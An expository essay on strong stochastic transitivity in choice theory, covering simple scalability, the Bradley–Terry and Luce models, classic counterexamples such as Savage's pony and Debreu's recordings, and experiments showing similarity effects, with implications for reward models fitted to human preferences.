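# How similarity and dominance break strong stochastic transitivity, and what follows for Bradley–Terry reward models

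## What strong stochastic transitivity requires, and which models assume it

Strong stochastic transitivity is a consistency condition on choices between pairs of options when choosers vary in what they pick. If they usually choose a over b and b over c, the condition requires them to choose a over c at least as often as they choose a over b, and at least as often as they choose b over c. Psychologists and economists have worked with this condition since the 1950s and have been finding exceptions for almost as long. The exceptions tend to occur when some of the options closely resemble each other, or when one option is plainly better than another in every respect.

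Exceptions to strong stochastic transitivity matter because many statistical models of choice assume it. One is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses pairwise comparisons to give each option a single score. AI developers use it when they train systems on human judgements.

### Why choice needs probabilities

In the textbook theory of preference, a person either prefers a to b or does not, and transitivity means that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. But Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, began from the observation that a person offered the same options twice may well choose differently the second time, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed.

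Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, collected figures on how often people change their choices when they see the same options again. When two gambles have about the same expected value but differ in risk, participants who see the pair twice switch roughly a quarter of the time. In a larger study from 2001, John Hey gave 53 people the same hundred choices between gambles in five sessions and paid them according to the gambles they picked. On average they changed 11 percent of their choices between the first session and the second, and 9 percent between the fourth and the fifth. Nobody was fully consistent across the first two sessions. Some of this may be indifference, since Hey's participants could not declare a tie. But indifference does not easily explain the results of a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee raised the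 prize in a gamble step by step. The rate of acceptance climbed along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping at some threshold. Psychologists get similar curves when people judge which of two sounds is louder.

So theorists replaced the yes-or-no preference with a choice probability. P(a,b) is the probability that a chooser offered only a and b picks a. The chooser cannot abstain, so P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1, and P(a,a) is defined as 1/2. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes two interpretations of this probability. In psychology and experimental economics, it usually describes one person's repeated choices. In the analysis of consumer demand, it is the share of a population that prefers a to b, and each member may be perfectly consistent. The definitions below work for either interpretation, though evidence about a population need not apply to its individual members.

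### Three versions of transitivity

Once preferences are probabilities, transitivity comes in several strengths. All three of the standard versions start from the same condition, that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2. They differ in what they conclude about P(a,c):

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(a,c) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c).
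- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(a,c) is at least the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

If P(a,b) = 0.6 and P(b,c) = 0.8, the weak rule requires P(a,c) to be at least 0.5, the moderate rule at least 0.6, and the strong rule at least 0.8. The strong rule implies the moderate rule, which implies the weak rule.

The weak rule requires only that majority choices form a consistent order. Tversky, the psychologist who did much of the early work here, considered it the most general probabilistic version of transitivity and held that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation. It is also very permissive. If a beats b and b beats c, each 95 percent of the time, the rule still holds when a beats c only 51 percent of the time.

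He and Natenzon count rankings of choice probabilities to measure how much more the moderate and strong rules exclude than the weak one. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each more than half the time, and the three probabilities all differ. The weak rule allows all six rankings of these probabilities by size. The moderate rule excludes the two in which P(a,c), the probability that a beats c, is smallest, and the strong rule allows only the two in which it is largest. With five options, fewer than one in seventeen of the rankings that satisfy the weak rule also satisfy the moderate one.

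The exact theorems require slightly stronger versions of both rules, with strict inequalities. The strong rule then also requires P(a,c) to be strictly greater than the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c) whenever both are above 1/2. The moderate rule requires P(a,c) to be strictly greater than the smaller of the two, unless all three probabilities are equal. In the running example, P(a,c) must exceed 0.8 under the strong rule and 0.6 under the moderate one.

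The weak rule doesn't need this addition because it already rules out a tie between a and c in the example. If P(a,c) were exactly 0.5, c would beat a at least half the time. Since a also beats b at least half the time, the rule would require c to beat b at least half the time. But c beats b only 20 percent of the time, so P(a,c) must be above 0.5.

No finite experiment can distinguish a probability of exactly 0.8 from one slightly above it, so these clauses make no empirical difference. They do cause some confusion in the literature, because Tversky and his co-author Edward Russo used the name "strong stochastic transitivity" only for the version with the strict clause, while most later authors use it for the version without.

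### Simple scalability

Strong stochastic transitivity is harder to avoid than it looks, because it follows from the most natural way to model choice, which is to give each option a number and use those numbers to determine the choice probabilities.

The name for this assumption is simple scalability. Each option x has a score s(x), and there is a function F such that

P(a,b) = F(s(a), s(b)),

where F strictly rises with the first score and strictly falls with the second. Nothing else about the pair enters the formula. It does not matter whether a and b are two near-identical bicycles or a bicycle and a horse, so long as the scores are the same.

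Rieskamp and colleagues derive the strong rule in two steps. Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time, so P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 means s(a) ≥ s(b), and P(b,c) ≥ 1/2 means s(b) ≥ s(c).

1. Keep a and swap its opponent b for c. The new opponent scores no higher, so a does at least as well: P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b).
2. Keep c as the opponent and swap b for a. The new challenger scores no lower, so it does at least as well: P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c).

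Together, the two steps imply that P(a,c) is at least the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c). With the example numbers, the first step gives P(a,c) ≥ 0.6 and the second gives P(a,c) ≥ 0.8. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both above 1/2, every inequality in the argument is strict, so the strict clause also holds.

In 1969 Tversky and Russo proved the converse. Whenever choice probabilities satisfy the strong rule, with its strict clause, there are scores and a function F that reproduce them. The two assumptions are therefore equivalent, so a reliable violation of the strong rule rules out every model that gives each option a single number and combines those numbers with a function of the required kind. Tversky and Russo's own experiment, in which people judged which of two rectangles was larger, produced such violations.

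Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives a full proof of the theorem. Ryan shows that the proof does not use Tversky and Russo's assumption that no option beats another every time, although He and Natenzon still list such a condition beside the theorem.

The strict clause, however, is necessary. Ryan adapts an old example in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each exactly two times in three. That satisfies the strong rule in its "at least" form. But a would need a higher score than b, and simple scalability would then require a to beat c more often than b does, when in fact they beat c equally often. Data like these allow at most a weaker kind of scale, which ranks the options correctly but lets some differences in score have no effect on comparisons with a third option.

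### The substitution form

There is another way to state the strong rule, and it shows more clearly what the rule forbids. Suppose a does at least as well against c as b does. Then a does at least as well as b against any other opponent d:

if P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c), then P(a,d) ≥ P(b,d).

The choice of opponent never changes which of two options has the better record. The opponent c can be b itself. Since P(b,b) is 1/2, any option that beats b at least half the time must also do at least as well as b against every other option.

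Strong stochastic transitivity is easily confused with a weaker condition, which says that if a beats c strictly more often than b does, then a beats d at least as often as b does. Ryan's counterexample separates the two with three options. The first beats the second 75 percent of the time and the third 67 percent of the time, while the second and third split evenly. The weaker condition holds because an option that does better than another against one opponent never does worse than it against a different opponent. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it would require the first option to beat the third at least 75 percent of the time.

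To derive the substitution form from the strong rule, suppose that a does at least as well as b against c, but b beats a more than half the time. If a also beats c more than half the time, the strict clause makes P(b,c) greater than P(a,c), which contradicts the first assumption. The argument is similar when a does not beat c more than half the time.

The substitution form also makes the harder half of Tversky and Russo's theorem fairly easy to see. We can score each option by its probability of being chosen over a fixed reference option, which can be any of them. In the running example, if P(a,c) is 0.85 and c is the reference, the scores are 0.85 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c itself. By the substitution form, two options with the same score have the same choice probabilities against every option, so the scores alone fix every choice probability. An option with a higher score also has a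 strictly higher choice probability against every option, so the scores meet both requirements of simple scalability.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, define strong stochastic transitivity using the table of choice probabilities. It holds if the options can be ordered from best to worst so that the probabilities never fall from left to right along a row and never rise from top to bottom down a column. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove that this is equivalent to the "at least the larger" definition without the strict clauses. They wrote the proof because they could not find one in print.

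### The Bradley–Terry model

Simple scalability leaves the function F almost entirely open. The Bradley–Terry model fixes it. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it does so through the logistic function:

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

The formula is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929 (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). The main alternative, Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, uses the normal distribution's S-curve instead of the logistic one.

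The formula is easiest to work with in odds. If a beats b with probability 0.6, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and under the model the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in scores. Differences in scores add up along a chain, so odds multiply. In the example the odds of b over c are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The odds of a over c must then be 1.5 × 4 = 6, which makes P(a,c) = 6/7, or about 0.86. So where the strong rule sets a floor of 0.8, Bradley–Terry commits itself to one number. (Thurstone's curve also gives about 0.86, and in practice the two are hard to tell apart.)

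The same property has a symmetrical form, the product rule:

P(a,b) × P(b,c) × P(c,a) = P(a,c) × P(c,b) × P(b,a).

Each side of the product rule is the probability of a cycle if the three choices are independent. On the left, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and on the right the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Under the model the two cycles are equally likely, and in the example each has a probability of about 0.069. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that, if no probability is 0 or 1, choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula if and only if every triple of options satisfies the product rule.

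The product rule sometimes predicts very well. Cattelan uses a survey in which 303 Viennese economics students compared six universities in pairs. Counting each "no preference" as half a vote, London beat Paris with 66 percent and Paris beat Milan with 65 percent. The product rule then predicts 78 percent for London over Milan, and the observed share was 77 percent. In another triple from the same survey, St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 52 percent and Barcelona beat Milan with 55 percent, but St. Gallen beat Milan with only 51 percent, which is below the minimum that even the moderate rule requires. With about 300 students, though, each share has a sampling error of around three percentage points. The rules apply to the underlying probabilities, so an observed share slightly below the minimum doesn't establish a violation.

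The scores in the formula have no zero point, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged. As Cattelan remarks, two people can give identical comparisons although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a second derivation of the formula, which assumes that each option's value fluctuates around its score and that the chooser always takes the option with the higher value at that moment. If the fluctuations follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution) and are independent across options, the logistic formula follows. Independence is a substantial assumption when two options share most of their features, because a passing mood that raises the value of one would presumably raise the value of the other.

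A reward model is trained on human comparisons of AI responses to give each response a numerical score. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

### How the models nest

Score-difference models are more general than Bradley–Terry but less general than simple scalability. They make P(a,b) some increasing function of s(a) − s(b), such as the logistic curve or Thurstone's normal curve. He and Natenzon order these models by generality and give the condition on choice probabilities that characterises each.

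| Condition on the probabilities | Model | P(a,c) if P(a,b) = 0.6 and P(b,c) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Bradley–Terry | 6/7, about 0.86 |
| Acyclicity (no cycles of a certain kind when one compares the probabilities of different pairs) | Score-difference models | above 0.8, by an amount that depends on the curve |
| Strong transitivity, with strict clause | Simple scalability | above 0.8 |
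| Moderate transitivity, with strict clause | Moderate utility model, which also takes account of a distance between the two options | above 0.6 |
| Weak transitivity | The same formula with a looser notion of distance | above 0.5 |

Each row is a strict special case of the row below it. Bradley–Terry therefore covers only a small part of what the strong rule permits, so data can obey the strong rule and still fit Bradley–Terry badly.

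Shah and colleagues illustrate the gap with four cars whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and whose comfort follows the same order. A buyer always chooses the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise goes by comfort, with some randomness. Suppose the buyer chooses car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8. The buyer always chooses car 2 over car 4, because their fuel economies differ by 12 kilometres per litre. In a score-difference model, the first two probabilities imply that the score gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 must then be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, so the buyer should choose car 1 over car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 over car 4, but the probabilities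 are 7/8 and 1.

These choices still satisfy the strong rule in its "at least" form. If the buyer took the more economical car nearly always instead of always, the choices could satisfy the strict clause too, but no score-difference model would fit them better. Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of options from four up, some probabilities obey the strong rule but stay a fixed average distance away from every score-difference model, whatever its curve.

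## The thought experiments: two recordings, a pony and a bicycle, Paris and Rome

Some of the earliest objections to strong stochastic transitivity came from thought experiments. One kind starts with two very different options and slightly improves one of them. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen published an example in 1958.

Georgescu-Roegen had worked with choice probabilities long before that. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) describes his 1936 article on consumers who cannot tell at once which of two things they prefer. He described their choices with probabilities, an idea he took from psychologists' research on the smallest differences people can perceive. In his view, the usual theory of fixed preferences held only as a limiting case, for consumers with plenty of time to choose. Economists almost never mentioned this work before 1950.

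### A slightly better bicycle

In the 1958 example, as He and Natenzon present it, a consumer chooses between two bundles of goods, A and B. Comparing them involves many difficult trade-offs, and the consumer picks each bundle half the time. A third bundle, A+, contains everything in A plus a little more, so the consumer always picks A+ over A.

The strong rule then fixes the choice between A+ and B:

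1. P(A+,A) = 1, which is at least 1/2.
2. P(A,B) = 1/2, which is also at least 1/2, so the rule applies.
3. P(A+,B) must be at least the larger of 1 and 1/2, which is 1.
4. No probability exceeds 1, so P(A+,B) = 1.

A consumer who was evenly torn between A and B must therefore never choose B again. But the trade-offs that made the choice hard remain, so one would expect P(A+,B) to be only slightly above 1/2. The moderate rule permits this, since it requires only that P(A+,B) exceed 1/2. Georgescu-Roegen also stated that rule in 1958, and Jacob Marschak later credited him and the economist John Chipman with formulating it.

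In a 1965 survey, Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes credited the same example to the statistician Leonard Savage. In He and Natenzon's retelling, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The store owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for minor improvements such as a bell, but the child still hesitates. When a parent then makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the better one. If the child was evenly split at the start, strong stochastic transitivity implies that the child should always choose the better bicycle over the pony.

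Tversky's 1972 version uses a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the trip to Paris with a small cash bonus. As before, the traveller is equally likely to choose either city but always takes Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, so the strong rule implies that the traveller always chooses Paris with the bonus over Rome. That might well be true if the bonus could pay for a separate holiday in Rome, but the rule implies the same for a few coins, provided the traveller never turns them down.

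The conclusion is almost as hard to believe without the exact tie and the perfect certainty. Suppose the child takes the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99 percent of the time, and the plain bicycle over the pony 55 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the child to take the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least 99 percent of the time.

If the child leans slightly towards the pony instead, the argument fails. Suppose the pony beats the plain bicycle 55 percent of the time. The pony can then rank between the two bicycles, so under the strong rule the bicycle with the bell could beat the pony as little as 55 percent of the time. The argument works again if we add a third bicycle, slightly worse than the plain one. If the plain bicycle beats it 99 percent of the time, the pony must beat it at least 99 percent of the time as well. So whichever way the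 child leans, under the strong rule a trivial change to the bicycle must turn a hesitant choice into a nearly certain one.

The Bradley–Terry model produces this result even without the third bicycle, because its odds multiply along a chain. The odds are 99 to 1 for the bicycle with the bell over the plain bicycle and 45 to 55 for the plain bicycle over the pony. Multiplying them gives odds of 81 to 1 for the bicycle with the bell over the pony, a probability of about 98.8 percent.

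### Two recordings of the same symphony

Gérard Debreu, an economist, raised a different problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Luce had proposed a rule for menus of any size. Each option x has a positive value v(x), and a person facing a menu picks x with probability

v(x) / (sum of the values of everything on the menu).

With only two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, with v(x) equal to e^(s(x)). It makes further predictions for three or more options that choices between pairs cannot test.

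Debreu imagined somebody choosing among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. In the figures usually quoted from his review, the listener chooses Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and chooses evenly between the two Beethoven recordings. Values of 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording reproduce these probabilities. When all three recordings are available, Luce's rule gives Debussy a probability of 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7 and Beethoven the remaining 4/7. The rule therefore predicts that a listener who prefers Debussy to either Beethoven recording will choose Beethoven more often than not, only because there are two recordings of the symphony. It seems more natural for the two recordings to split the 2/5 probability that either one would have against Debussy alone.

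The choices between pairs satisfy the strong rule. Debussy beats the first Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and the two Beethoven recordings tie, so the rule requires Debussy to beat the second with probability at least 3/5. The actual probability is exactly 3/5, which is enough because the strict clause does not apply when the two recordings tie. Starting from the second recording gives the same result. The product rule also holds, since both sides equal 3/5 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 0.12, so a Bradley–Terry model fits these pairs exactly.

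Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, recast Debreu's objection with a train and two buses that differ only in colour. A traveller might choose evenly within every pair and still take the train more often than either bus when all three are available. No Luce values produce this pattern or come close to it. They then add a third bus and let each bus beat the train with probability 0.6. If the traveller doesn't care about colour, the train keeps its 40 percent when all four are available and each bus gets 20 percent, so the train is the most popular option even though it loses to every bus in a pair.

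In their airline example, the options overlap only in part. One airline flies to two destinations, and two rivals each fly to a different one of them. Travellers are evenly split between the destinations and do not care which airline they fly. Against one rival, the larger airline gets everyone who wants the destination that only it serves and half of those who want the other, for a share of 3/4. When both rivals are present, it competes on both routes and gets 1/2. Luce's rule instead predicts 3/5, because a 3/4 share against each rival implies that the larger airline has three times the value of either one.

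| Full menu | Choices between pairs | Luce's rule for the full menu | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy, two Beethoven recordings | Debussy over either recording, 3/5 | Debussy 3/7 | Debussy more often than Beethoven |
| Train, two buses | 1/2 in every pair | Train 1/3 | Train more often than either bus |
| Train, three buses | Each bus over the train, 0.6 | Train 2/11, about 0.18 | Train 0.4 |
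| Large airline, two smaller rivals | Large airline over either rival, 3/4 | Large airline 3/5 | Large airline 1/2 |

The obvious repair is to count near-identical options as one before applying Luce's rule. But it is hard to decide which options are identical, as Gul and colleagues point out. For someone who chooses vehicles by colour, a red bus and a yellow bus are not duplicates. Gul and colleagues therefore call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing any other option, whatever else is on the menu. This definition avoids guessing what people care about, but applying it requires data on choices from many menus.

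### Pairs and menus

Retellings sometimes merge Debreu's example of the recordings with Savage's example of the pony. They are easy to confuse because each has two similar options and one dissimilar option, and in the pony story all three are in the shop at once. But Savage's argument uses only choices between pairs, and those choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. The pairwise choices in Debreu's example satisfy it, and his objection concerns the choice among all three options.

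Pairwise choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity refute both Luce's rule and the Bradley–Terry model. The kind of failure Debreu described refutes only Luce's rule for larger menus. It doesn't appear in pairwise comparisons of the three records, so it is compatible with a Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choices.

Writers use the name "independence from irrelevant alternatives" for two conditions, one on pairs and one on menus. Rieskamp and colleagues, citing Tversky and Russo, call it logically equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. That equivalence holds for the condition on pairs, which is the substitution form of strong stochastic transitivity.

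Gul and colleagues use a condition that compares groups of options. If a chooser picks from group A over group C at least as often as from group B over group C, the same must hold when any other group replaces C. When every group contains a single option, this is the substitution form. With larger groups it is much more demanding, and they prove that only Luce's rule satisfies it, given a sufficiently rich variety of options.

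The example with three buses violates it. People choose the first bus over a second bus half the time, but choose the train over that second bus only 40 percent of the time, so the first bus does better than the train against a single bus. Against two other buses, the first bus gets only a third of the choices while the train still gets 40 percent, so the train does better.

### Tea, coffee and wagers

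Debreu's review soon led to an experiment. *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects* (Becker, Degroot and Marschak, 2007, the online edition of a 1963 paper) begins with someone who chooses tea over coffee more often than not. The person then sees a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. Becker and colleagues doubted that this person would now choose coffee more often than tea, but Luce's rule implies this whenever tea's share against a single cup of coffee is between one half and two thirds. Debreu's figure of 3/5 is in that range.

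Becker and colleagues used wagers instead of drinks in their experiment, which let them study Debreu's problem by counting how often participants chose each option. They assumed that participants had different preferences among the wagers, defined by choice probabilities, and set out to decide between two models. Half a century later, Gul and colleagues describe systematic violations of Luce's rule in the experimental literature and credit Debreu with anticipating the best known of them.

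*Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974), a reprint of the same paper, states that Luce's rule assigns values only if no option beats another every time. A defender of Luce could use this restriction to set aside the original pony story, in which the better bicycle always wins, but not the version in which it wins 99 percent of the time.

### What imagined choices can settle

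The probabilities of 1 and 1/2 are stipulated, not measured from a child's choices, and the example relies on the reader's judgement that adding a bell to the bicycle would not make the child always choose it over the pony. This is enough to undermine the strong rule as a standard of rational choice. A child who always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the one without, but still hesitates between it and the pony, hasn't made a mistake. Anyone who called the child irrational would have to explain why a slight improvement to one option should make a hard comparison easy.

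The rule is harder to refute with thought experiments when it is taken as a description of behaviour. We can't tell by intuition whether people would choose the bicycle with the bell 52 percent of the time or 80, or how often such cases occur outside examples designed to produce them. But intuition can help researchers decide where to look for violations. He and Natenzon note that Tversky and Russo's experiment with rectangles has the same structure as Georgescu-Roegen's example, with two options that are easy to compare and a third that differs from both.

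The stories also don't separate similarity from dominance. The bicycle with the bell closely resembles the plain one and is at least as good in every respect, and either fact could explain why the child chooses between them so quickly. Two nearly identical bicycles, one with a better bell and the other with a better saddle, would be similar without either dominating the other. A good bicycle and a very different one that is worse in every respect would show dominance without similarity. Experiments can vary the two separately.

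The stories also don't specify whether the probabilities describe one person's hesitation or differences between people. The psychologist George Katona complained in 1953, in a passage that Lenfant quotes, that theorists could always blame a change of tastes when behaviour contradicted utility theory. Differences in taste between people can similarly explain the choices here. Suppose half the children in a town always want a pony, the other half always want a bicycle, and all of them like bells. Across the town, the bicycle with the bell beats the plain one every time, while each bicycle beats the pony half the time. The town's choices break the strong rule exactly as those of Savage's child do, although none of the town's children hesitates. Only repeated choices by the same children could distinguish the two cases.

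## Experiments on similarity: rectangles, gambles, celebrities and frogs

In 1969 Tversky and Russo studied similarity using rectangles, whose areas can be measured, unlike how much a person values something. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon reproduce the results for three of these rectangles. Two had the same area but different shapes, and when the inmates compared them, they picked each one half the time. The third was slightly larger than both and close in shape to one of them. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against the similar rectangle, but only 67 percent of the time against the dissimilar one.

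This violates the strong rule, so no model with one score per rectangle can produce it. The two smaller rectangles tie, and the largest beats the similar one 85 percent of the time, so it should beat the dissimilar one at least that often.

### Why a right answer helps

The rectangles illustrate the similarity effect, which is that people tell similar options apart more reliably than dissimilar ones when the difference in value is the same. (In 1972 Tversky used the same name for Debreu's problem with larger menus, which is a separate matter.) This is hard to test with preferences, because choices are usually the only evidence of what the options are worth to the chooser, and how to infer values from choices is what is in dispute. The areas of rectangles can be measured directly. The largest rectangle exceeded each of the other two by the same area, yet the inmates chose wrongly 15 percent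 of the time when comparing it with the more similar rectangle and 33 percent of the time with the less similar one.

Neither of the two rectangles of equal area beat the other, so the inmates as a group did not see the tall one as larger than the squat one, or the reverse. This answers the objection that people judge a rectangle by how large it looks, which may differ from its area.

This reply works only for the group, because He and Natenzon give percentages for the inmates together, not for each inmate. Suppose half the inmates overestimate tall shapes and the other half overestimate wide ones. Their errors would cancel in the comparison of the two equal rectangles, pull the comparison of the largest with the dissimilar rectangle towards 50 percent, and hardly affect the comparison between similar shapes. Because the task has a right answer, differences in taste can't explain the results,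 but differences in how people see still could.

### How often preferences break the rule

Most of the other early experiments asked people what they wanted. Rieskamp and colleagues cite work from 1958 to 1977 and conclude that the evidence against the strong rule is overwhelming. For three studies they give the share of triples, meaning sets of three options, in which the choices broke it:

- In 1961 Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt asked people to choose between monetary gambles with different variances. The choices broke the rule in 25 percent of the triples.
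- In 1962 Betty Griswold and Duncan Luce used gambles for cigarettes, which the participants actually received. The rate was 26 percent.
- In 1971 Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno showed people pairs of celebrities and asked which of the two they would rather talk to for an hour. The rate was 46 percent.

Celebrities seem well suited to testing for the similarity effect because they fall into groups. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) point out in *Comparison and choice* that Gandhi and Churchill are fairly easy to compare because both can be judged on vision, political skill and integrity, whereas Gandhi and Charlie Chaplin differ in so many ways that people may complain they are being asked to compare apples and oranges.

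This is an illustration, but Medin and colleagues also describe an experiment on the same point, which Slovic and MacPhillamy published in 1974. Participants compared two students. Both students had a score on one dimension, such as English skills, and each also had a score on a dimension where the other had none, such as quantitative skills. A dimension counted for much more when both students had a score on it. Warning participants against this didn't reduce the effect.

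To judge from the three violation rates how badly the strong rule fails, we need to compare them with the rates we would expect in other circumstances. If three options form a consistent majority order but the sizes of the three choice shares are otherwise random, the strong rule fails two thirds of the time, because it allows only two of the six possible rankings of the shares. The observed rates are well below that, but we would expect some violations even if the strong rule were true.

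### How many violations sampling error produces

If a chooser follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and picks a over b with probability 0.60 and b over c with probability 0.60, then the chooser picks a over c with probability 0.69. If an experimenter offers each pair 20 times, each observed share has a standard error of 10 or 11 percentage points, which is larger than the true nine-point gap the experimenter is looking for.

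Apparent violations are therefore common. When the observed shares for a over b and b over c are both at least one half, the share for a over c falls below the larger of them 37 percent of the time. That figure assumes the experimenter knows the true order of the options. In practice, the experimenter has to infer the order from the same data, and sometimes b beats a by chance or the majorities form a cycle. If we rank the options by their observed majorities and leave out triples with a tied pair, 46 percent of the remaining triples break the rule. A chooser who never violates strong stochastic transitivity can therefore match the rate for celebrities.

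The figure depends heavily on the options and on the number of choices:

| True probabilities: a over b, b over c, a over c | Choices per pair | Apparent violations, if the experimenter knows the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.69 | 20 | 37% |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.69 | 100 | about 13% |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.99 | 20 | about 6% |

More data doesn't always help. Suppose the chooser finds all three options equally good. Every true probability is then one half, and the strong rule holds in its "at least" form. Ignoring ties, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. They form an order the rest of the time, but the pair that should have the largest share has it in only a third of those cases. So the data break the rule in three triples out of four, whether there are twenty choices per pair or a thousand.

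We can't tell from this how much of the 25, 26 or 46 percent was sampling error. The three studies also used different options and different amounts of data. We therefore can't settle the question from the raw rates, and the higher rate for celebrities is no evidence that people are less consistent about celebrities than about cigarettes.

A better test is to look at which triples break the rule and how, because the similarity effect should produce a pattern that sampling error doesn't. Suppose b and c are similar, and a differs from both. The effect should raise the share choosing b over c above the share choosing a over c, which breaks the rule. If a and c are the similar pair, the effect should raise the share choosing a over c, and the triple should satisfy the rule by a wide margin.

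Counting violations in triples that contain a similar pair isn't enough to show that similarity causes them. Similar options are often close in value, and the calculations above show that sampling error causes more violations when values are close. A violation points to similarity as the cause when the similar pair has the share that is too large. If similar options were merely close in value, their share would be near one half.

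### Gambles in which neither option dominates

In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) built 36 gambles by combining six prizes ($3 to $56.70) with six probabilities of winning (5 to 94 percent). They used the 225 pairs in which one gamble had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. Neither gamble in a pair dominated the other, so dominance can't explain the results, though it can in the story of the two bicycles.

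Three groups of Berkeley students judged the pairs. The first had 48 students, and the second had 24, who were paid and knew that they would play one of the gambles they chose. The third had 40, who judged gambles with losses instead of prizes. The students picked a gamble from each pair and then rated how strongly they preferred it, from 0 to 80.

Mellers and colleagues thought that the strong rule might still hold for such ratings. For example, the traveller torn between Paris and Rome could prefer Rome with an extra dollar to both plain Rome and Paris by just one point. These ratings would be consistent with the rule, although the choices look like a violation.

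The median strength ratings violated strong stochastic transitivity in 32 percent of the 400 triples in the first group, 36 percent in the paid group and 23 percent in the group facing losses. When Mellers and colleagues ignored the strengths and counted only which gamble each student had picked, the rates rose to 44, 49 and 64 percent.

They also looked at where the violations fell. These tended to occur in triples where at least one pair of gambles was close on one dimension and further apart on the other. Their example has three gambles that each pay about $1.57 on average:

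- i: a 52 percent chance of $3
- j: a 5 percent chance of $31.50
- k: a 9 percent chance of $17.50

The students preferred i to j with a median strength of 10, j to k with 22, and i to k with only 12. The strong rule requires at least 22 for i over k. The strongest preference was between j and k, which offer similar chances of winning. The same pattern appeared in 52 percent of individual students.

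Mellers and colleagues describe j and k as close in probability and further apart in prize. That depends on the measure, since the chance of winning rises from 5 to 9 percent and the prize from $17.50 to $31.50, both by a factor of 1.8. But j and k are clearly more like each other than either is like i, which is enough for the example to fit the similarity effect.

Students reported a preference of strength 22 for j over k, stronger than in either dissimilar pair. If similarity only made a small difference easier to notice, the preference should have been clear but weak, like the traveller's preference for the extra dollar. With these gambles, similarity seems to have made the remaining difference matter more.

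Rieskamp and colleagues use another triple from the same experiments, in which each gamble pays about 87 cents on average. People chose a 29 percent chance of $3 over a 5 percent chance of $17.50 59 percent of the time, and they chose that second gamble over a 9 percent chance of $9.70 72 percent of the time. The strong rule then requires them to choose the first gamble over the third at least 72 percent of the time. They did so 51 percent of the time, which is below even the 59 percent that the moderate rule requires.

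Rieskamp and colleagues explain in a footnote that they converted these shares from the strength-of-preference ratings, so they aren't records of repeated choices. The sampling error is also large. Even the largest group had only 48 students, which gives each share a standard error of about seven points. If we treat the shares as independent, the shortfall of 21 points is roughly twice its standard error. The triple was also picked out of 400 because it illustrates the point. But Rieskamp and colleagues add that the finding appeared both with and without financial incentives.

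The full set of triples is better evidence than either example. Mellers and colleagues fitted a model to the ratings in which a dimension counts for less when two gambles are close on it. For gains, the model predicted that 31 percent of the triples would violate the strong rule, and 32 percent did. For losses, it predicted 27 percent, and 23 percent did. These predictions are not independent, because the weights were estimated from the same ratings, but they do show that a fairly simple effect of similarity can produce about as many violations as the researchers found.

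### Sure things and frog calls

A 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer gives a cleaner example, because the effect changes direction. Rieskamp and colleagues report the result as a violation of the substitution form, which is equivalent to the strong rule. Each choice was between a sure amount and one of two gambles, and participants' pay depended on the outcomes. Both gambles paid zero on average, but the standard deviation of the outcomes was 5 cents for the low-risk gamble and 50 cents for the high-risk one.

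| | Chosen over a sure loss of 1 cent | Chosen over a sure gain of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamble | 75% | 30% |
| High-risk gamble | 56% | 50% |

People chose the low-risk gamble more often than the high-risk one when the alternative was a sure loss, but less often when it was a sure gain. The substitution form of strong stochastic transitivity rules out this reversal.

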